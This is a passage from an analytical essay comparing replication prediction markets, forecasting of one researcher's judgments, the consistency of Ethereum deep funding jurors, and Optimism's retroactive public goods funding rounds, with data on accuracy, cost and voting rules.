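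The organisers had a practical reason to collect the weights this way. A maintainer who knows one project well can weigh all its dependencies in a single sitting, whereas 162 weights spread over 83 repositories would require somebody who understands each repository. But a few comparisons from every repository would show far more about which model to trust with the rest of the list.

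## Earlier tests in science: replication markets and sampled claims

Social scientists were betting on each other's work years before deep funding began. In a replication market, people bet on whether a published finding will hold when another team repeats the study with new data. Repeating a study is slow and expensive, so researchers, like a jury, can answer only a few of thousands of questions. Replication markets are useful for judging the design because the answers come from data, so researchers can check whether the forecasters were right.

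### When every bet settled

In the early projects, the organisers put a fixed list of studies on the market and set out to repeat all of them. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon 2021) pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings. If a price above 50% counts as a forecast of success, the markets were right about 75 findings (73%). Surveys were right about 68 (66%). Both were too optimistic by about ten percentage points on average.

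A simple rule based on p-values would have predicted the outcomes as well as the markets did. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, so smaller values are stronger evidence. About 74% of the findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would therefore have been right about 73% of the time. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) argues that rules of this kind do nearly as well as markets and are much easier to apply to thousands of articles. Market prices did contain some extra information, since their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the two p-value groups.

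The markets also needed many trades. Each attracted 76 on average, and it took 69 to achieve 90% of the improvement in accuracy. At 69 trades each, the 3,873 prices in GG24 would have needed about 267,000 trades, which only software could make.

Forecasts did less well in a more recent project. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered classic studies in social psychology and decision-making. Market prices implied that 70% of the findings would replicate, and 57% did. The correlation with outcomes was 0.43 for the market and 0.26 for the survey. The researchers concluded that repeating a study is much more informative than forecasting the result.

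### Prices that choose what to test

In November 2021, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 researchers trade on whether 41 online experiments would replicate (*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*). They announced in advance that they would repeat the 12 studies with the highest closing prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17, so bets on the remaining 15 would never settle.

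A correct share paid 1 token if the study was in the top or bottom group. It paid 8.5 tokens if the study was one of the two drawn at random from the 17, because each had a 2 in 17 chance of selection. Shares in the other 15 paid nothing. Chen, Kash and colleagues had doubted that anyone would use this remedy, which divides the reward by the probability of selection.

Traders still took part even though their bets might not settle. They made about 108 trades per study, more than in the earlier markets, and at least 56 on every study. But almost two-thirds of the studies did settle, and the team gave each trader $50 worth of tokens, or about $200 per study across all traders.

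| Group | Success rate implied by prices | Studies that held up |
|---|---|---|
| 12 highest prices | 87% | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| 12 lowest prices | 30% | 4 of 12 (33%) |

Extreme prices were therefore about right, unlike in the Kleros film market, where the films selected for their high prices were badly overpriced. Twelve studies per group are too few to be sure of this. Researchers judging published experiments also have more information than strangers guessing one man's taste in films.

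The traders had filled in an unpaid survey before the market opened, and the survey averages had a correlation of 0.90 with the closing prices. The survey averages predicted the outcomes almost as well as the prices did, with a correlation of 0.48 compared with 0.51. The market's average error was smaller, at 0.35 compared with 0.42, but the difference in squared errors could have been due to chance. Most of the useful information was available before anyone had money at stake, and Holzmeister and colleagues suggest a simple poll as a cheaper alternative.

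Even here, somebody had to choose what counted as success. The bets settled on whether the repeat found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, which 14 of the 26 did. Another criterion is whether the new result falls within the range predicted from the original study. By that criterion 15 succeeded, but nine studies had a different outcome than under the first. Six of the 12 highest-priced studies would have failed by the second criterion, compared with three of the 12 lowest-priced.

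The second criterion is lenient towards small original studies, whose results are so imprecise that they are compatible with almost anything. It would still have made the market look worse than useless, because traders were asked, and paid to answer, a different question. Asking a deep funding jury what "matters to Ethereum" leaves far more room for this kind of disagreement.

### Three thousand claims in SCORE

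The largest trial was part of SCORE, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A team called Replication Markets collected forecasts on 3,000 claims from published papers. A separate team planned to test about 100 of them (3.3%) on new data and to reanalyse existing data for about 100 more. It did not tell the forecasting team which ones. *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), a call for forecasters, said that about 200 claims would be chosen at random.

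The forecasters worked through about 300 claims a month, beginning in September 2019. Gordon sets out the planned rules for each round.

1. For one week, forecasters answered survey questions about claims in batches of ten.
2. Trading then opened for two weeks. Each trader received 300 points and lost any that were not invested by the close.
3. A winning share paid one point if the other team tested the claim. All shares in an untested claim paid nothing.
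4. At the end of the project, the organisers would divide about $9,000 per round among the traders in proportion to the points they had earned.

The organisers expected about ten claims to settle in each round, so each settled claim carried $900 in prize money. Averaged over all 300 claims, the prize was $30 per claim. This was far less than the $200 per study in the later decision market, but more than the $10 that Buterin hopes will be enough for AI traders. Because the total was fixed, testing fewer claims would have raised the prize for each tested claim, much as it does with question tokens.

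The pandemic delayed the replications, and in 2021 the organisers expected them to finish in 2022. Traders from the first round would then have waited about three years to learn whether any of their bets had paid.

About a third of the prize money didn't depend on the replications. The organisers awarded it for survey answers after each round, using surrogate scoring. This method compares each forecast with a stand-in for the truth, derived from everybody's forecasts, and corrects for how often the stand-in is likely to be wrong. The four top scorers on each batch of ten claims won $80, $40, $20 and $20. Forecasters could therefore earn money quickly, but they earned it for being close to a corrected consensus.

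At first the surveys asked separately how a claim would fare on newly collected data and on similar data that already existed. After five rounds the organisers found little evidence that forecasters distinguished between the two, and dropped the second question. The two chances may be similar, or forecasters may have been giving one overall verdict on each paper. None of these projects varied the share of claims tested while keeping the prizes the same, so they can't show how much less effort forecasters make when most bets never settle.

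A trader could also do better by guessing which claims the other team would test. In the early surveys, the organisers asked whether a claim was more or less likely than average to be chosen, and their analysis plan included a check on whether traders held more shares in the claims that were tested.

### How much the traders could change

Each claim's opening price was based on its p-value: 80% for 0.001 or less, 40% for values up to 0.01, and 30% for anything higher. Charles Twardy, who led the project, reports in *Aschwanden's teaser subtitle* that this rule alone had been 60–70% accurate.

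Under the planned pricing formula, a trader needed about 68 points to move a claim from a starting price of 80% down to 50%. A trader with 300 points could do this for only four of the 300 claims, so changing most of the starting prices would have taken many traders. If no one traded on a claim, its starting price stayed in place, as did the AI model's starting weights in GG24.

SCORE's rule gave good starting prices. Prices averaged about 50% in the early rounds, and 49% of the 164 papers that researchers tried to replicate held up, according to *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) from the Center for Open Science, the non-profit that coordinated the replications. The optimism of the earlier markets had largely disappeared, perhaps because the starting prices drew on their record. But predicting which papers will fail is harder than getting the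 average right.

### The results

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) scored the forecasts against 37 replications, about 1% of the claims. It compared Replication Markets with repliCATS, a project without a market in which small groups discussed each claim before giving their estimates.

| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
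|---|---|---|
| Forecasts on the right side of 50%, median | 73% | 68% |
| Range | 68–76% | 59–78% |
| Chance of ranking a successful claim above a failed one | 76% | 76% |

On 37 claims, the gap between 73% and 68% is two claims, and the 73% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The Center for Open Science gives higher accuracy figures, 76% and 78%, for each project's best-performing measure. These figures match the tops of the two ranges. Picking the best of several measures after seeing the outcomes makes forecasts look more accurate than they are, because the best score is partly due to luck.

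So betting did about as well as talking, and no better than in the earlier projects. Twardy had hoped for more, writing in *Predicting replicability* (2021) that 80–90% accuracy should be possible. He pointed out that the early markets were one-off events without feedback. SCORE had many rounds, but the outcomes that settled the bets arrived long after the last trade, so its forecasters could not learn from them either. Model builders can learn what a jury values from its verdicts only if organisers publish some of them while the builders can still use them. GG24 did this, which also let entrants copy the answers.

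### Machines on the same task

SCORE also funded three automated systems. Synthetic Markets, from Pennsylvania State University, had bots trade with one another. MACROSCORE and A+ analysed papers and their claims by other methods. Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) found in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* that all three failed to separate the claims that held up from those that didn't.

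The developers had many human forecasts but only a few replication outcomes, so they designed the systems to predict what human experts would say. The systems had modest success matching the overall spread of human scores. This is a weak test, because a system can produce the right mixture of high and low scores but attach them to the wrong claims. Distilled human judgement also uses models to imitate people, but it scores them question by question, which would have exposed this fault.

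Those systems came from a programme that began in 2019. In 2025, the Center for Open Science launched a public competition to test whether newer language models could do better. Teams could use language models, AI agents or any other automated method, and the Center gave them data from earlier replications for training. In the first round, ten teams predicted the outcomes for 132 claims. Each team's score was the average squared gap between its forecasts and the outcomes, so lower is better. No team beat 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. The researchers in the 2021 decision market had scored 0.19, but on different studies, most of which had been selected for their extreme prices, and such studies are easier to predict.

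Models have improved quickly since then, so this result may not last. But it shows a gap in the basic contest, which always produces a winner. If an organiser had run that round as a distilled judgement contest, the entry closest to the 132 outcomes would have supplied the forecasts for every other claim on the list, even though coin flips would have been as accurate. An organiser can prevent this by entering a simple baseline, such as equal weights or a p-value rule, and using the models' answers only if they beat it by a clear margin.

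In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) ran markets with only people, only bots, and both together. According to a review on PREreview, the study had 97 participants and tested the forecasts on 30 SCORE outcomes. The bot-only markets priced every claim between about 62% and 76%, so they predicted successful replication all 30 times. The mixed markets had the lowest average error in sociology and political science, the human markets did best in psychology, and the two were almost level in economics. With only 30 claims divided among these fields, these differences could easily be due to chance.

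Each participant's pay in the study depended on one market drawn at random, yet most said in surveys afterwards that they had traded on what they believed about the claims, with little strategic play. This agrees with the theory that random settlement still gives people a reason to be honest, at least when they know that one of their markets will count.

### Predicting one researcher

The trial closest to Gooen's idea of predicting a trusted reviewer took place in 2019. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking claims in non-fiction books. Part 2 of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes how she picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that Britain's laws favoured industry more than continental Europe's did.

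Van Nostrand first spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a rough estimate. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. They gave a range of probabilities instead of a single number to show how unsure they were. She drew eight of the ten claims at random and spent a total of six hours judging them. She then chose two of the eight at random and spent another three hours on each. For the other six, she waited a week, reread her notes and gave new answers. The organisers found her highly consistent.

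Two groups of forecasters took part. The first was 19 people recruited through forecasting platforms and events connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. The second was recruited later from an online platform where people do small tasks for about $15 an hour.

| | Average score (0 is perfect) | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates | about −4 | giving 5% to something that happens |
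| Online workers | about −4 | the same |
| Recruited forecasters | −0.5 | giving 70% to something that happens |

The organisers estimated that the recruited forecasters cost 20% more per claim than asking Van Nostrand directly, counting the value of everyone's time except the organisers' own. Part 1, on what the trial means, reports that each dollar spent on the forecasters bought about 72% as much information as a dollar spent on her. Multiplying the two figures suggests that the forecasters supplied about 86% of the information she gained by doing the research. The online workers' forecasts were worse than having no forecasts, because they were further from her conclusions than her own first guesses.

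The 86% is probably generous. Van Nostrand's quick estimates scored badly partly because they were too confident, so a forecaster could improve on them a great deal just by expressing more doubt. The organisers suspected this was why most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim. The first forecaster may also have often been the best, or later ones may have copied the visible average. A much smaller group might have done nearly as well for much less money.

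The judge and the forecasters also influenced each other. Before researching a claim, Van Nostrand read a summary of the sources and arguments in the forecasters' comments, with their opinions and probabilities removed. She estimated that this saved her up to an hour on some questions, but it also meant that the forecasters had chosen part of the evidence she used to judge them. She later saw their full predictions and changed none of her answers. This suggests that she didn't simply copy them, but it shows little about how the evidence they chose affected her, because she had already used it to reach her answers.

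The online workers' poor performance may matter for deep funding, where Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta want to hide jurors' identities from traders. Nobody told the online workers whose judgement they were predicting, whereas the first group knew and could read her past work. If knowing the judge was a large part of the first group's advantage, hiding jurors' identities could make forecasts worse. The trial can't show whether it was, because the online workers were also less experienced and put in less effort.

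### From data to opinion

In deep funding, the jury gives opinions, and at some levels it judges only a small share of the questions. Each kind of experiment tested only one of these conditions, so neither shows how well forecasters perform under both at once. SCORE tested few of its thousands of questions, but each could be answered with new data. Van Nostrand gave opinions, but she judged eight claims out of ten, so forecasters could expect most of their work to count.

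SCORE gives some support to the claim that people will forecast a long list when only a few answers pay, if the prizes are large enough. Its accuracy figures don't transfer to deep funding, where jurors' opinions settle the forecasts. When forecasters were ten percentage points too optimistic about published findings, organisers learned this from the replications and could set lower starting prices in later markets. If a panel of researchers had settled those bets by giving their opinions, the panel would probably have shared the optimism, the forecasters would have been paid for it, and nobody would have noticed. The organiser of a deep funding jury has no new data to check for the same mistake, and can only ask the same jurors again, or ask others, and see whether the answers agree.

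## How consistent the human jurors are

Deep funding's records allow part of that check, because two or more jurors sometimes compared the same pair of projects. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 pairwise comparisons. Thirty jurors compared core Ethereum projects, such as clients and programming languages, and the other 21 compared the general-purpose software those projects depend on.

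| | Core projects | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 402 | 209 |
| Different projects | 35 | 144 |
| Pairs with exactly two answers | 60 | 28 |
| Both jurors chose the same project | 63% | 89% |
| Median time per comparison | 2.8 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

*The Pairwise Paradigm* (2025), an essay by a designer whose earlier work led to the voting tool these jurors used, calls their choices "remarkably consistent" and recommends using pairwise voting much more widely in funding. But two jurors guessing at random would agree half the time. The 63% is 38 of 60 pairs, and random guessing would produce at least that much agreement about 3% of the time. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 74%. The 89% is 25 of 28 pairs, so the range is 73% to 96%.

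Each juror may still be right more often than two jurors agree. If there is a right answer and each juror independently finds it with probability *q*, two jurors agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Agreement of 63% then implies that a juror is right about 76% of the time, and agreement of 89% implies about 94%. This assumes all pairs are equally hard.

The dependency figure is probably due in large part to easy questions. Allan Niemerg reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the early dependency lists mixed vital libraries with build tools and formatting packages, and that maintainers found it absurd to compare the two. Jurors agreed least on the core projects, where their answers matter most because far more money is at stake.

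Two later counts look similar. Niemerg found that jurors in the trial disagreed 40% of the time about which project should rank higher. Gasquez analysed the 407 published comparisons and found that jurors were unanimous on 58% of the 69 pairs judged by more than one juror. If each of those pairs had two or three jurors, guessing would have produced unanimous answers on about 44%. The three counts probably share many of the same votes, so they are not independent evidence.

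### Fast answers and slow ones

While designing the jury process, the team debated whether jurors should spend five seconds or ten minutes on a pair. *The Pairwise Paradigm* puts the ideal at about 30 seconds, on the grounds that extra time did not produce meaningfully better judgements in deep funding's data.

The evidence for this is thin. Each answer's time is measured from the juror's previous answer, so it includes typing the explanation and any interruptions. For core projects, multipliers were neither larger nor smaller when jurors took longer. When two jurors compared the same pair of dependencies, the slower juror usually gave a smaller multiplier but rarely chose a different project than the faster juror did.

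None of this shows which answers were better, because there was no correct answer to compare them with. Jurors also take longer on hard pairs, which could hide a benefit from thinking longer. The median times were well over a minute, so most answers took much longer than the recommended 30 seconds. A better test would be whether two slow jurors agree more often than two fast ones on the same pair, but 88 pairs are too few for that.

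### How many times more?

Jurors have more trouble with the multiplier than with the choice. The median multiplier fell from 5 to 1.8 after fitting, and Niemerg concluded from this that jurors exaggerate, partly because they had no reference point for a reasonable number.

Jurors' disagreement about which item is worth more could explain most of that gap. Suppose 72% of jurors say that A is worth five times B and 28% say that B is worth five times A. Two jurors drawn at random then disagree 40% of the time, the rate Niemerg found. The list of values that best fits their answers, by least squares on the logarithms, makes A worth only about twice as much as B. So the fall from 5 to 1.8 is weak evidence that individual jurors exaggerate.

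Gasquez found better evidence in the answers of individual jurors. Some said that A was worth three times B, and B twice C, but that A was worth only twice C, although their first two answers imply that A is worth six times C. No juror gave circular answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but jurors had few opportunities to contradict themselves. The median juror made only 12 comparisons among 47 repositories. If the pairs were random, such a juror had about a 2% chance of comparing all three pairs within some group of three repositories.

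Gasquez's notes on deep funding describe the expert comparisons as "inconsistent, noisy, and low in statistical power". This is harsher than the essay's verdict but compatible with it. Jurors' choices give some information about which project matters more, but their multipliers give much less about the size of the difference. There were also too few answers to identify the bad ones. In Gasquez's data, 78.5% of the pairs had only one juror, and the six busiest jurors made 28% of the comparisons. One juror's multiplier of 999 between Solidity and Remix helped give Solidity about a quarter of the money, and a few more opinions on that pair would have shown how unusual it was.

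### Mistakes and real disagreements

Jurors can give different answers because some made mistakes or because they disagree about what matters. Adding jurors helps only with the mistakes.

Suppose everyone on a jury means the same thing by "important to Ethereum", but each answer is typically off by a factor of 2.7 and is as likely to be too high as too low. The average of 25 such answers, calculated in logarithms, is typically off by a factor of 1.2, and the average of 100 by a factor of 1.1, because the high and low errors mostly cancel out. They would not cancel out if all the jurors overrated a project for the same reason, such as its fame.

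Now suppose the jurors make no mistakes. Sixty per cent care most about keeping the network running and say a client is worth four times as much as a developer tool. The other 40% care most about attracting developers and say the tool is worth four times as much as the client. On average, the client comes out at 1.3 times the tool, which no juror believes. Adding a thousand jurors from the same population would only make the 1.3 more precise. If the proportions were reversed, the tool would be worth 1.3 times the client. So the result depends on who sits on the jury, even when every juror answers carefully.

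The most direct way to tell the two apart is to ask a juror the same question again some weeks later. If the answer changes without new information, it was partly noise. Forecasting researchers did something similar with Van Nostrand, but the published analyses of deep funding's jurors don't report a test like this.

Removing jurors who seem unreliable could remove opinions instead of errors. One entrant in the 2025 trial treated jurors with widely spread multipliers as inconsistent. A judge of the write-ups objected in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* that a juror can like A much more than B, and B slightly more than C, without being inconsistent. Another team left out jurors who had answered rarely or whose comparisons fitted together badly, and its predictions got worse. The team suspected that it had removed minority preferences, but also thought the data were too scarce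 to throw any away.

A jury can contradict itself even if each juror is consistent. Suppose one juror ranks three projects A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three jurors prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *The Pairwise Paradigm* argues that such circles are information about a community with varied values, and that an organiser can treat them as ties and divide the money equally. Equal division is sensible in this example, but jurors who click at random produce circles too, so an organiser who treats every circle as a sign of varied values will sometimes divide money according to noise.

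Gasquez suggests letting developers, funders and users each maintain their own weights on the same graph, so that whoever provides the money can choose among them. This keeps real disagreements visible instead of averaging them away. But there would be no single list that everyone accepts, and each group would need enough jurors of its own.

### Twenty complete evaluations

Finding enough jurors for even one list has been difficult. In the trial, the organisers took about nine months to collect roughly 650 comparisons from 45 people, many of whom they had approached personally. For GG24, Niemerg spent three months building a better app, Verdict, and opened it to the public in December 2025. Buterin and an Ethereum Foundation account shared the announcement. About 50 people logged in, and about 20 completed every step.

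Niemerg concluded that motivation was the main obstacle. Most of the data came from people Mehta had contacted directly, and the best came from his guided sessions with maintainers. Maintainers needed to talk through what "impact" meant before they could put numbers on it, and few did this well alone. But a guide who attends every session can steer everyone towards the same interpretation, which would make the jurors appear to agree more than they otherwise would.

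The app may also have driven people away. The ENS login, one of the most common complaints, could take ten seconds and failed for some users. Several jurors felt anxious about choosing the three most valuable repositories when they did not know all 98. Niemerg dropped a question about the least valuable repository because answering it meant reading the whole list. Without figures for how many visitors left at each step, it is hard to say how much of the shortage comes from motivation and how much from difficulties with the app.

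*The Pairwise Paradigm*, which advocates pairwise voting, argues that the method works best with a large, varied group who have some knowledge of the field, and less well with a few experts who have already formed opinions. Deep funding has mostly relied on small numbers of experts, which is a reason to doubt that the method suits its jury. During the trial, one senior member of the Ethereum community complained that the comparisons made it harder to express the weights they already had in mind.

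### Simpler questions, better-chosen pairs

The simplest remedy is to drop the multiplier and ask only which project matters more. Both Gasquez and *The Pairwise Paradigm* favour this, and GG24's operators wrote in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* that it would be worth piloting. Jurors could answer faster, and they would no longer be able to enter multipliers such as 999.

However, a juror who only chooses between two projects doesn't indicate how large the difference is. An organiser has to infer it from how many jurors choose each project, as the Bradley-Terry model does. Telling a twofold difference (67% of votes) from a fourfold one (80%) takes about 90 jurors if the organiser has only the votes on that pair. Comparisons with other projects reduce the number of jurors needed, but most pairs in the trial had one juror. Dropping the multiplier therefore makes sense only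 if doing so brings in many more answers.

There is also some evidence that people can report intensity. *The Pairwise Paradigm* cites research in which people's numerical ratings of their own well-being predicted later actions, such as moving out of a neighbourhood they disliked. A commenter on the essay argued that preferences do come in degrees but people have poor access to them. The essay's author agreed, but replied that if the numbers mostly reflect mood or personality, somebody has to clean them up, which returns power to organisers such as GG24's three-person committee.

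Organisers can also use active ranking, in which software tracks how uncertain each pair's result is and shows jurors the uncertain pairs more often. A pair with no votes is very uncertain, one with two votes on each side is less so, and one with four votes for the same project is less uncertain still. *The Pairwise Paradigm* speculatively estimates that this could reduce the work to ten comparisons per project. For GG24's 98 seed repositories, that means 980 comparisons, or about eight hours of juror time at 30 seconds each and 46 hours at the 2.8-minute median. GG24 had collected 200. Gasquez has given a much higher figure of over 3,000 actively chosen comparisons for about 100 projects to reach a relative error of 10%.

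Active ranking cannot distinguish mistakes from differences in values. If the software starts each pair with one imaginary vote on each side, it treats a pair with about 20 evenly split votes as roughly as settled as one with six or seven unanimous votes. The extra votes are useful if jurors find the pair hard, but largely wasted if they understand it and want different things. The chosen pairs also no longer represent the whole list, so the organisers would still need a separate random sample to score the models.

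### Paying jurors, or requiring them

GG24's evaluators received only social recognition, while the round set aside $25,000 for a contest among model builders. By the operators' estimate, each evaluator's 13 questions would take between 26 minutes and more than four hours. If the average were two hours, paying 50 evaluators $100 an hour would cost $10,000.

*The Pairwise Paradigm* warns that payment would attract some people who only want the money, and a fee per comparison would reward them for rushing. Organisers could repeat a few questions to catch careless jurors. They should not pay jurors for agreeing with the final result. Gasquez notes that ranking jurors by how close they are to that result would favour average opinions, and the jury would then look more consistent because members with unusual views had learned to hide them.

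Niemerg's rule that each repository must supply an evaluator before it receives money would produce 980 seed comparisons, almost five times as many as GG24 had, from people who know the software well. But these evaluators would be judging their rivals and, unless the organisers prevented it, their own projects. Some would also rush through the comparisons to get the grant. The rule would exclude valuable projects whose maintainers are too busy or don't want to take part, and Gasquez says one of deep funding's goals is to let projects receive money without participating. He suggests rewarding maintainers for their comparisons instead of making every grant depend on them.

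## Optimism's badgeholders and the limits of human review

GG24 recruited about 50 people to answer a sample of its questions. Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, recruited up to 145 and asked them to judge every project that applied. Its programme, retroactive public goods funding, pays for free software, teaching and other shared work after its value has become visible. Buterin argued that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful. Developers who expect such rewards should also do more of this work. The first four rounds gave away more than $100 million, as Briman, Talmon and colleagues (2026) report in *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding*.

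Optimism calls the voters badgeholders. The group is larger than a committee, but the public cannot join. For Round 2, the Optimism Foundation, which ran the programme, picked 21 of them and token holders elected 10. The rest were voters from Round 1 and people other badgeholders nominated.

Buterin described the first round in *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021), and Optimism published its own reviews of the next two, *RetroPGF2* (2023) and *RetroPGF 3* (2024). Carl Cervone, a co-founder of the data group Open Source Observer, analysed the later ballots in *Opening up the ballot box again (RF4 edition)* and *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)*. Amounts from Round 2 onwards are in OP, Optimism's token.

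| Round | Voters | Projects funded | Money | What each voter judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, October 2021 | 22 | 58 of 76 eligible | $1 million | Projects, by quadratic vote |
| 2, March 2023 | 69 | All 195 eligible | 10 million OP | Projects; the median voter supported 30 |
| 3, November–December 2023 | 145 | 501 of 643 eligible | 30 million OP | Projects; the average voter scored about 200 |
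| 4, June–July 2024 | 108 | 230 of over 400 applicants | 10 million OP | Metrics; the median voter used five of 16 |
| 5, 2024 | 111 | 79 of about 130 applicants | 8 million OP | 20 to 30 projects in one category |

### Five minutes per project

In Round 1, Buterin used the website ethereum.cn to show how much a voter might need to know. To tell whether it was an excellent project, a mediocre one or a scam, a badgeholder had to read Chinese, know the Chinese Ethereum community and understand what non-technical readers find useful. He thought practically none of the 22 badgeholders could do all this. Recruiting voters from more countries and fields would help, but each project might still have only one to five voters who understood it. The others influenced the result even if they abstained, because the formula treated a missing vote as a vote to give the project nothing.

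Round 2 had more than twice as many eligible projects as Round 1, and badgeholders complained most about the number of projects. Every project received money. Each voter controlled about 145,000 OP on average, so 1% of a ballot was worth about 1,450 OP.

Round 3 had 643 projects, more than three times as many as the previous round. The median badgeholder who answered Optimism's survey spent 16 hours on the round. Spread over 200 projects, that is less than five minutes each, even with no time spent on meetings or messages. Reviewing all 643 for ten minutes each would have taken 107 hours. One badgeholder reported spending hundreds of hours, but others described their method as "spray and pray", giving rough scores to many projects instead of careful ones to a few.

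### How the counting rules rewarded fame

Round 3 set each project's reward by the median of the votes it received, so abstaining no longer counted against a project. With only three votes, two friends could decide a grant, so a project also needed at least 17 votes. Its median had to exceed 1,500 OP.

Because the median set each project's result, a small vote could hurt a project more than an abstention. Suppose ten voters who know a project well give it 100,000 OP each, and eleven who barely know it give it 2,000 each. The median is 2,000. If two of the eleven had abstained, it would have been 100,000. Cervone's *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box* (2024) describes real cases. Modular Crypto received 50 votes, including 18 above 25,000 OP, but 31 small votes and one zero kept its median low. Immunefi received 52 votes, including six zeros, and had a median of 130,000 OP. With one fewer zero,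 its median would have been 165,000.

Applicants who were short of 17 votes had good reason to campaign. In a small poll, which Optimism calls unrepresentative, badgeholders reported receiving more than 15 private messages each from applicants. One badgeholder pointed out that a project already sure of 17 votes had reason to approach only people who loved it. Several others compared the round to a popularity contest.

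The ballots fit that description, though they don't prove it. The average project received 34 votes, twice the minimum, but 142 projects failed one of the two tests. Badgeholders chose which applications to review, often picking projects they already knew and liked. Cervone found that projects with many votes tended to have higher medians. Part of this pattern may reflect merit, since good projects become well known, but an unknown project of equal quality was less likely to be reviewed.

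Optimism had tried to reduce the work by letting badgeholders publish lists of suggested amounts for others to use. Specialists were meant to review their own fields, and everyone else would borrow their conclusions. But any badgeholder could make a list, and most of the 20 most-used lists gave no clear reasons for their amounts. The lists were better for discovering projects than for deciding how much to give them. One badgeholder thought they encouraged groupthink and laziness.

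Lists also exposed conflicts of interest. Badgeholders could include their own projects, and Optimism only recommended that they disclose it. A handful abused this to promote themselves. Rev, in *Rev's RPGF3 Retro*, objected to such lists and suggested removing the amounts. Open rule-breaking seems to have been rare, and the harder problem is that people who know a field usually work in it. Cervone, for example, was a voter, an applicant and the maker of many lists in the same round. Excluding everyone with such ties would remove many of the voters best able to judge.

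### What counts as impact

Optimism told badgeholders to apply the principle "impact = profit", meaning that people should earn as much from the network as they contribute to it, but there was no agreed measure of either impact or profit. Buterin's review records a dispute from Round 1 over whether projects with other income should get less. In the forum thread *RetroPGF Round 2 Voting Rationale*, one voter planned to focus on projects with little or no commercial funding. The questions in *LauNaMu's RetroPGF3 voting methodology* include whether women lead a project, whether it serves a particular region and whether the voter can personally attest to its impact.

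These differences affected the results. Of the 52 votes on Immunefi, six were for zero and seven were for at least 500,000 OP, and 32 other projects split voters similarly. Cervone suspected that venture capital funding divided voters most clearly. More reading time would not settle this kind of disagreement, because two voters can know all the relevant facts about a company and still differ over whether its investors should already have paid for its work.

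Hindsight therefore helped less than Buterin's argument for the programme implied. Voters can see whether a project survived and found users, but they still have to estimate what would have happened without it and decide what they value. Optimism was unhappy with the outcome too. The top 20% of applications by fee revenue received only 5% of the rewards, and most of the top 30 recipients served Ethereum as a whole.

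### Voting on metrics

Round 4 covered only applications running on Optimism and related networks. Open Source Observer scored each on 16 metrics, such as the transaction fees it generated and the number of new users it attracted. Badgeholders chose metrics and gave them weights, so they did not need to know any of the 230 projects. Their combined weights determined how the money was divided.

The humans still had considerable influence. Cervone found three groups of voters and simulated the result each would have produced alone. About a quarter of voters put most of their weight on fees, and under their ballots a project at the edge of the top 10% would have received 16 times as much as the median project. The ratio would have been 6 under the ballots of a group that preferred flatter metrics, compared with 9 in the actual result.

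But voters could choose only among things somebody had managed to measure. In a survey before the round, 39% of respondents wanted to reward the quality of network activity and 16% its growth. In the vote, voters gave the growth metrics 41% of the weight and the quality metrics 9%. Only 38 people answered the survey, so their preferences may have differed from the voters'. Cervone also suggests the quality metrics were weak, because better ones had not made the final list.

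Voters found the task much easier, and most felt that the top projects deserved their rewards. But in *Season 7*, a forum thread about the following year's budget, one citizen asked who really thought that Layer3 should have received the maximum of 500,000 OP. The citizen suspected that people liked the round because it spread the money less evenly, and that it ranked projects no better than later rounds did.

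Applicants could also change their projects to suit the metrics. Cervone noted that more than 50 projects made their code public to apply, and it was unclear whether they would keep working in the open afterwards. In Round 3, applicants had reported their own figures and often chose flattering ones. Round 4 used public records and filters for trusted users, which are harder to fake. Final rewards correlated most strongly with the number of trusted monthly users and only weakly with raw transaction counts, which a project can inflate with bots.

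### Smaller ballots, flatter results

Round 5 returned to judging projects but gave each voter only one category, which reduced each voter's load from about 200 projects to fewer than 30. If overwork had caused the even spread of money in Round 3, Round 5 should have spread the money less evenly.

Round 5 distributed its funding more evenly than any earlier round. The top project, go-ethereum, received 235,000 OP, only 2.5 times the median, whereas the top projects in Round 4 had received 38 times the median. Of the 111 voters, 80% gave something to every project in their category. Voters logged 19 conflicts of interest among 2,926 project votes, so self-dealing is unlikely to explain the result.

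In *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, Cervone explains that voters like to give everyone 1% or 2% but hesitate to give anyone more than 10%. He estimated from memory that a small project would end up with 1–2% and a large one with 3–5%. A large project could then get more by applying as five small ones. Some recipients had split their applications, though not necessarily for this reason. Upnode received 285,000 OP for three applications, compared with 62,000 for one in Round 3, and libp2p received 384,000 for four, compared with 298,000. Protocol Guild's reward fell from 663,000 to 223,000. GG24's operators kept the multiplier because they feared that projects would split up to get more money, and Round 5 suggests that the fear was reasonable.

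Expertise helped somewhat. If only the experts had voted, go-ethereum would have received 146,000 OP more. About 80% of respondents to a survey after the round preferred the experts' allocation to the non-experts', according to Cervone's notes. Experts mostly agreed on which projects belonged at the top but disagreed widely on how much those projects should get. Cervone concluded that people are good at judging which of two projects is more valuable but bad at judging by how much, which matches the evidence from deep funding's jurors.

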